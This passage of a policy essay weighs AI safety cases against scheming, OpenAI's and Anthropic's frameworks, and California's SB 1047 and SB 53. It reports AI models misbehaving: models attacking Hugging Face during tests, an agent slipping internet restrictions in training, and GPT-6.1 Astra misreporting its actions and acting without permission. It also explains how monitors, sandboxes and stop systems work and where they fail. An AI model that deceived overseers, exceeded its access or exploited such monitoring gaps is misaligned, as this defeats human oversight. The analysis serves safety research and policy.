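2. The model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Researchers adjust a feature linked to whether the model treats a statement as true, so that it acts as if it believed that it was talking to a real person and nobody was watching. They then repeat the capability tests and offer it staged chances to misbehave. Its scores don't rise, and it never takes the chance.
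3. The model hasn't learned to hide from the detectors, because the developer never used the features in training. Anthropic thinks that a model would need implausible abilities to disguise its own internal activity without that feedback.

To support the first claim, researchers would train three "model organisms", each malign in one of the ways they consider most plausible. The detectors would have to respond every time one of these models misbehaved, but not in harmless situations. Switching the features off would also have to stop the misbehaviour, as evidence that they help cause it. Anthropic's sketch assumes that all these experiments succeed, though nobody had run them.

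Even catching all three models would prove fairly little. Detectors that could catch only 37% of all kinds of malign model would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, the detectors could still miss up to 63% of the kinds. Researchers would also have built all three models, and a model that turned malign by accident might work differently.

False alarms are a problem too. If the detectors wrongly ended one session in a billion, the imaginary chat service with a billion requests a day would have roughly one false alarm a day, and the developer would have to withdraw a harmless model within about a week. The developer could make the detectors less sensitive, but they would then miss more real plots.

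### How much evidence would be enough

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any company could make a full safety case for AI that beats the top human experts at nearly all mental work, at least if it arrives within four years. Their standard is that a company's AI should have less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the life of the company.

Much of their doubt concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing hidden goals. The sceptics see about a 15% chance that the evidence from the model's design, from model organisms and from its behaviour will all turn out well. Even if it does, they think they would still see a 3% chance that the model was scheming.

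The gap between 3% and 0.25% can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if the model is honest than if it is scheming. Dividing the old odds of scheming by the ratio gives the new odds:

Odds at 3%: 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.0309

Odds at 0.25%: 0.0025 / 0.9975 ≈ 0.0025

Ratio needed: 0.0309 / 0.0025 ≈ 12.3

The sceptics put the figure at 13 to 1, which is close enough. The answer depends a good deal on the starting point and the goal.

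| Chance of scheming before the new evidence | Ratio needed to reach 0.25% | Ratio needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Suppose an honest model always passes a certain test. For the test to give a ratio of 12.3, a scheming model must pass it at most 8% of the time. To show this at 95% confidence, researchers would need to test 36 model organisms and catch all of them. Anthropic's sketch has only three. The new test must also add to the evidence that brought the estimate down to 3%, so running the same kind of test again wouldn't count for much.

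The developer could instead make a control argument, that monitoring and restrictions would stop even a scheming model from doing serious harm. The sceptics think there is a 40% chance that a company could not reduce risk tenfold this way and stay competitive. On that estimate, the chance of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction is about 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, and a tenfold reduction is still slightly too small. The company would also have to protect the model's weights against theft by the most capable governments, which the sceptics consider very difficult within four years.

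The sceptics estimate, optimistically, that AI systems built shortly before the dangerous one could add about six years' worth of safety research. But about five of those years would come from systems so capable that they would need safety cases of their own, because a scheming system could sabotage the research.

All of these figures are personal judgements, and the arithmetic pessimistically treats a scheming model as certain to cause a catastrophe. A target of 1% would also need only a threefold reduction, and the sceptics think control has a 75% chance of achieving a fourfold reduction. Theft of the weights would remain a problem at either target. I find the direction of the argument more convincing than the numbers, because it is much easier to believe that a model is probably not scheming than to show that the chance of scheming is a fraction of a percent.

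### What other industries mean by a safety case

The sceptics assume that a developer first builds a model and then looks for evidence that it is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have misunderstood safety cases on this point. In the industries that developed safety cases, starting formally with British nuclear power in 1965, engineers start the safety case with the design and keep revising it until they scrap the system. AI researchers tend to write theirs at the end, to justify a release.

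Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers test how an engine copes with hitting a bird, but they call it safe because of choices they made throughout its design, and the tests are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues think the usual AI safety case amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems at release and didn't find any. In their view, a proper one would also cover earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data so that the model knows less about weapons, or whether to build a more capable design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

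Feakins and colleagues also have narrower complaints. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators might turn good safety cases into fixed standards, although British industry adopted safety cases because they were more flexible than fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues conclude that if AI developers borrow the name without the methods, the record of safety cases elsewhere gives no reason to trust theirs. The result could be what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision already made.

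This is a fair criticism of much of the AI work, and it partly answers the sceptics. Careful training could make scheming less likely, so a developer with good evidence about its training might start well below 3%. But nobody knows which training choices keep a model honest in the way that aircraft engineers know, from decades of experience, which design choices prevent accidents. For now, a record of training choices is therefore much weaker evidence than the equivalent record for an engine.

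### The pledge to pause

A safety case matters most when the developer can't make one. The sceptics expected companies to continue anyway, because a pause long enough to fix the problem might last years and would end a company's chances of competing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the 2025 version also called for an "affirmative case" that named the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

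Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the strongest models.

The sceptics broadly agree with this, and think that a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause alone. But the leaders of a less responsible company will probably reason the same way about their own. The change also means that a failed safety case no longer has a fixed consequence, though Anthropic can still choose to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and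 that it said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents.

### Harm before release

In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, but OpenAI's rules concentrated on release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, models rated High needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only models rated Critical needed them during development. In July OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that outsiders can use and includes internal ones only "in some cases".

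Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new security measures.

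OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less serious case. A limited number of staff had begun using a model designed for long tasks in their ordinary work, and it failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Internal use gave OpenAI evidence that it couldn't get from tests, but OpenAI had to risk such failures to get it.

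In August OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on certain training runs and internal uses, and didn't cover every run in which a model had tools. OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that this would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

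Under that scheme, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the model unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first detection.

### A safety case for a training run

In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it published guidelines for the documentation it thinks developers should have to write before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear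 power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

The evidence covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff and AI agents check the training tasks for loopholes, since a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to cheat more generally. Developers should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop. The programs that grade its answers must not see its written reasoning, in case it learns to write reasoning that looks innocent. For containment, the developer has its own models attack the sandbox (the closed environment they run in) and keeps records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, a live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

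Under the guidelines, someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a new flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the developer should be ready to pause every affected run.

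Written dissent and a rule that new evidence can reopen the case are sensible protections against safety that exists only on paper. But all three people with a veto work for OpenAI, and would face the same release schedule that executives cited when they rejected the employees' warnings. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said the guidelines don't extend to internal or external deployment.

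The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full compliance with the guidelines would leave OpenAI far better off but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the guidelines rely on a list of risks, which may be incomplete. He also wants the developer to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if the sandbox stops it. That would be useful because a failed attempt is good evidence of what the model is trying to do.

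OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. By November it required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A central system called Control Room gives each task an identity, and the software that runs the model needs Control Room's permission before it produces any output. A task ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and if Control Room fails, the models covered by this rule stop too. The system makes stopping a task faster, but a person or another AI still has to notice the problem.

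Writing a case for every task also creates a lot of paperwork. If researchers start hundreds of tasks a week, reviewers might begin to approve the cases by habit, which is how paper safety usually starts.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Also in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become less honest with users about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused that month.

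OpenAI acted on evidence from its own tests even though a finished model and a release date were at stake, so the tests can clearly change a decision. The decision probably did OpenAI little harm, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

Failing an alignment test is much stronger evidence of misalignment than passing one is of alignment. A model that deceives users in a test has a problem, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults did show up in testing. A model that passes may be honest, or it may be scheming well enough to pass, which is the possibility that the sceptics' 3% represents.

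OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it. If OpenAI trains the model against the tests it failed, passing them next time will be weaker evidence. Under Anthropic's sketches, a developer should avoid this problem by not training on any measurement that its safety case will need later.

### Who checks the evidence

On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a process in which a model moves from research in a sandbox to use by staff and then to external release, with a safety review required before each move. During research OpenAI relies mostly on the sandbox and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how well the model behaves. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. Later, when the model has more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment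 and on limits built into the product.

This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues ask for, and it would have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI still judges its own evidence. The post says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. If the group only advises and OpenAI's leadership decides, as under the 2025 framework, nobody outside the company can stop a model from advancing.

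However, outsiders are starting to look at the evidence. In September Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements in detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
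| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

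Apollo's task resembles a safety case. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The four claims support one another, since finding no attempts in internal use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected one.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms restrict Apollo more than a scientist would like, but they are better than letting OpenAI approve the conclusions.

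Critics say the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had also asked for a broader study that included internal incidents. Three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

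Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside assessor, and an assessor without full access depends heavily on what employees say.

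In their open letter, the three researchers worried mainly that people would lose the ability to follow a model's written reasoning, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI's monitors depend on that reasoning, and so does the last of Apollo's four claims. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed that developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed level of ability, and that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

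To set the levels, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

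## Laws and bills: from California's SB 1047 to the proposals of November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own safety rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, but a law would be harder to drop. The best-known American bill on releasing powerful models is SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California on 7 February 2024. Its requirements changed considerably as the text was revised several times over seven months, which complicates its opponents' complaint that it demanded the impossible.

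### Excluding a hazardous capability

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The developer also had to allow a margin for safety and for anything people might do to the model after training.

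A hazardous capability meant the ability to help cause one of four kinds of harm, if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
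- any threat to public safety of comparable severity.

An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts trained the model further to bring it out. The determination was therefore an inability argument of the kind Clymer and colleagues described later that year, and its specification was a short list of catastrophes.

As a shortcut, the bill also let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a determination. But the developer had to predict these scores before training the model, when it could not simply measure them.

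A developer that could not make the determination still had a way to release its model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the developer had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol with tests. After training, it ran the tests and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless there was still an "unreasonable risk" that somebody could use the model to cause one of the listed harms.

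The determination excused a developer from most of the bill's duties, but the developer could sell a model without it. Under this draft, Anthropic could probably have released Claude Opus 4 much as it did in 2025.

A developer that made a wrong determination in good faith still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the other requirements.

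### Reasonable assurance

In April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test. By June, the test instead required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by excluding "full certainty or practical certainty".

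The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to train a model to test it, but had to decide about the exemption before training. The Chamber was right about this conflict but wrong to conclude that the bill would prevent developers from training frontier models at all. A developer without an exemption could still train its model after taking the required precautions.

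In its analysis of 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing. The committee removed the exemption. It also saw little sense in completely exempting some very large models from a bill that treated all of them as risky.

The committee's amendments would have required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model with such a risk. The committee feared a court might read this as an instruction to try their best, so the amendments prohibited release outright. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance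 from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model.

This was the closest SB 1047 came to requiring proof of safety before release. It would have placed the burden on the developer, with an outside auditor checking. But the auditor would have certified that the developer had met the bill's requirements, which is a weaker claim than that the model was safe.

The June text also had a serious weakness. It held developers responsible for copies of their models that other people had trained further, as long as that training used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the bill to cover a model. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across that much further training. OpenAI says a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked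 figures, which may be unreliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee nevertheless left the limit in place until 2027, when a new state agency could have revised it.

### Reasonable care

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. The bill's main duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

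Assurance concerns the model, while care mostly concerns what the developer did. Suppose a developer runs every test its competitors run, hires good red-teamers, and still misses an ability that lets a user shut down a power grid. Its assurance was wrong, but it may well have taken reasonable care. Courts have judged care for centuries, since it is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, but the comparison would have helped a careless developer if similar companies were careless too.

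The final text also kept a rule that a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The same rule applied to internal use, except for training and reasonable evaluation. It would therefore have covered a company's staff using an unreleased model for their ordinary work, but probably not the tests during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

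Other parts of the bill became weaker. It no longer required a certificate before release, and instead required developers to hire an auditor once a year. The state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty only for a violation that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and a first penalty could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a $100 million training run, that is $10 million, while many of the harms counted as critical only if they caused at least $500 million in damage. A court could also award damages.

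In *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Brookings says the attorney general could not have sued at all until harm was imminent or had already happened. That seems too strong, because the bill attached this condition to penalties but not to injunctions (court orders to do or stop something). A court could arguably have stopped a release because the risk was unreasonable, but the attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a judge.

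### Was it "virtually impossible"?

Opponents often claimed that the bill would require developers to prove that no possible use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings quotes a letter from researchers at the California Institute of Technology who called this "virtually impossible". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that it was unreasonable to make developers of a general-purpose technology "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" even before training. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in a newsletter for AI developers, made a similar complaint about liability, arguing that no AI builder could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to do $500 million of damage.

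Brookings agreed that such confidence was impossible, but replied that the bill had never required it. When the Caltech letter came out, the text required reasonable assurance and expressly said that this did not mean certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably contributed to the removal of that standard, and expected the change to bring less rigour in safety but more legal certainty.

The claim about every possible use does not defeat any of the drafts, because they all concerned a few kinds of very large harm and tolerated some risk. But critics could have made better objections to particular versions.

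Opponents could argue against the February draft that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. This is a good reason not to require a determination before training, and the Assembly committee accepted it. The argument was much weaker against the bill as a whole, because a developer that made no determination before training could test the finished model and try again to make one.

The June draft is the most vulnerable. A developer of a closed model might have given reasonable assurance by combining tests of its abilities with safeguards and monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model would have had to give it for copies it could neither see nor control. Brookings notes that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Reasonable assurance would then have depended almost entirely on the model being too weak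 to be dangerous, even after other people had trained it further. Supporters of the bill could answer that a law should stop dangerous models that anyone can alter. That is a fair reply, but supporters who make it accept that the requirement might have been a ban on very capable open models.

The final draft mostly avoids the problem, because a company can show what care it took even if it can't show that its model is safe. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the trade association NetChoice, still repeated the objection, quoting eight members of Congress who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The privacy point has held up better than the rest. The safeguards on Fable 5 and Astra depend on software that examines what users do, so a developer that relies on safeguards has to watch its customers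 more closely than one that can show its model is weak.

### The veto, and a law without the test

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He did not argue that developers would be unable to meet the bill's standard.

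His first objection is reasonable, but it is an argument for covering more models. His second works for harms that depend on where a company installs a model, such as a bad decision about a patient, but less well for weapons and hacking. A chatbot that plans holidays is performing a basic function, but if the same model can write an attack on a power company, a criminal can ask it to do that.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and can be liable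 for up to $1 million per violation.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to very large financial damage. This is more exact than SB 1047's "mass casualties", but the law doesn't require developers to show that the risk is below any level. A developer could publish an accurate report concluding that it didn't know whether its model was dangerous and release the model the same day, although embarrassment over the report might lead it to wait.

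### Who loses when nobody knows

Lawyers divide what people often call "the burden of proof" into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. A law can place the first on developers and the second on the government, and most recent AI proposals do something like this.

Two release rules may require the same tests and still produce very different results if one allows release unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous and the other withholds the model until somebody shows that it is safe. American law already uses both approaches. A company must show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but it can sell a dietary supplement unless regulators show that the supplement is unsafe.

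Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies want to release 100 models, five of which would contribute to a catastrophe. Evaluators find clear evidence of danger in two of those five and clear evidence of safety in 45 of the 95 harmless models. They can't tell whether the remaining 53 models are safe, and three of those are dangerous.

| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
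|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless danger is shown | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| Withhold until safety is shown | 45 | 0 | 50 |

The second rule blocks 50 more harmless models to stop three more dangerous ones. It is worth having if releasing one dangerous model does more harm than the good done by releasing about 17 harmless ones. That seems likely if the harm is a pandemic, and unlikely if it is bad legal advice. Better tests would shrink the group of 53, so the choice of rule would matter less. The choice matters more if models recognise tests, because evaluators then have to put more of the apparently safe models in that group.

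The choice also affects how hard developers look for danger. If a model may be released unless someone finds danger, the developer benefits from weak tests. If it can't be released until someone shows that it is safe, the developer has a reason to pay for strong tests, but also to look for a lenient examiner.

In another analysis, which looks back at SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that acting early on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI abilities jump suddenly.

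### What later proposals do with doubt

| Text | What it asks for | Who judges | What happens in case of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Grounds to exclude a hazardous capability | The developer, under penalty of perjury | Release with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remains |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Release, unless a court finds the remaining risk unreasonable |
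| SB 53, 2025 | A published framework and risk assessments | The developer | Release |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Scientists and the public | The ban continues |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Tests, published reports and an outside evaluation | An evaluator, then an agency and possibly a court | Release, if the evaluation was adequate |
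| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A report from any evaluator who finds imminent danger | An evaluator, then the Commerce Department, then a federal judge | Presumably release |

The Statement on Superintelligence is the strictest. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably. The burden of proof falls entirely on those who want to build it, and they must meet it before they start, so the rule would also prevent harm during development.

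The statement doesn't specify what evidence should persuade scientists, how many must agree or who counts them, so consensus gives developers no defined test to pass. Nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker models. A sceptic might conclude that the ban would never end. Its supporters could reply that developers shouldn't build a system if most experts can't be persuaded that it would be safe. The statement doesn't apply to today's models and doesn't help a company decide whether to release its next one.

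Anthropic (2026) set out a rule for existing companies in its June framework. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, publish the results, and regularly have an outsider examine them. The framework suggests that a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

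1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

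The first three violations concern missing or poor evidence, so the agency could act on them without knowing whether a model was dangerous. A developer couldn't protect itself by refusing to look for dangers. But an evaluator with plenty of time and access might still conclude that it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous. None of the four violations covers that case, so the release would stand.

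Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from officials who disliked them and make the evaluator's judgement decisive. Anthropic recognises that companies might seek out a lenient evaluator, and proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Timing is another weakness. A developer would publish a system card with each significantly more capable model but a full risk report only every six months, and the outside evaluator would mainly review the latest risk report. Anthropic itself released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so the public could use a model for months before an outside review of the company's overall risk appeared. If that review found a problem, the main remedy under the framework would be to stop the next release.

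The October draft bill would let a federal judge halt a release before launch, which is an improvement. But an evaluator would have to find "imminent danger", which seems harder to establish than the "significant risk" of the June framework. An evaluator might consider a 1% chance of a pandemic a significant risk and still not call the danger imminent.

Most of the texts that put the burden of persuasion on developers are statements of principle. One, by the advocacy group TechEquity, appears in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047. Under it, developers, vendors and deployers must demonstrate that their tools "do not create harm". The impossibility objection defeats a literal reading of this principle, because that reading covers every harm, however small, and sets no level of confidence. A legislator could fix this by naming the harms and the acceptable risk, as the drafts of SB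 1047 began to do.

On 18 November 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps, including the lack of "safety-proof evidence before release". A law could close that gap by requiring developers to submit evidence and letting them release unless the evidence showed danger, which would be close to Anthropic's framework. It could instead require the evidence to show safety. That would be prove-first release, and Parliament would have to decide which harms the law covered and how much doubt a regulator could accept.

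Altman and Brockman's proposal to make developers demonstrate their safeguards before each new level of ability is closer to the second kind. Like the first draft of SB 1047, it would require evidence before the more dangerous model exists, a timing that the Assembly committee rejected. But the evidence would be about safeguards, many of which a developer can test in advance, for example by having its current models attack the sandbox that will hold the next one. Even if those attacks fail, a more capable model might succeed.
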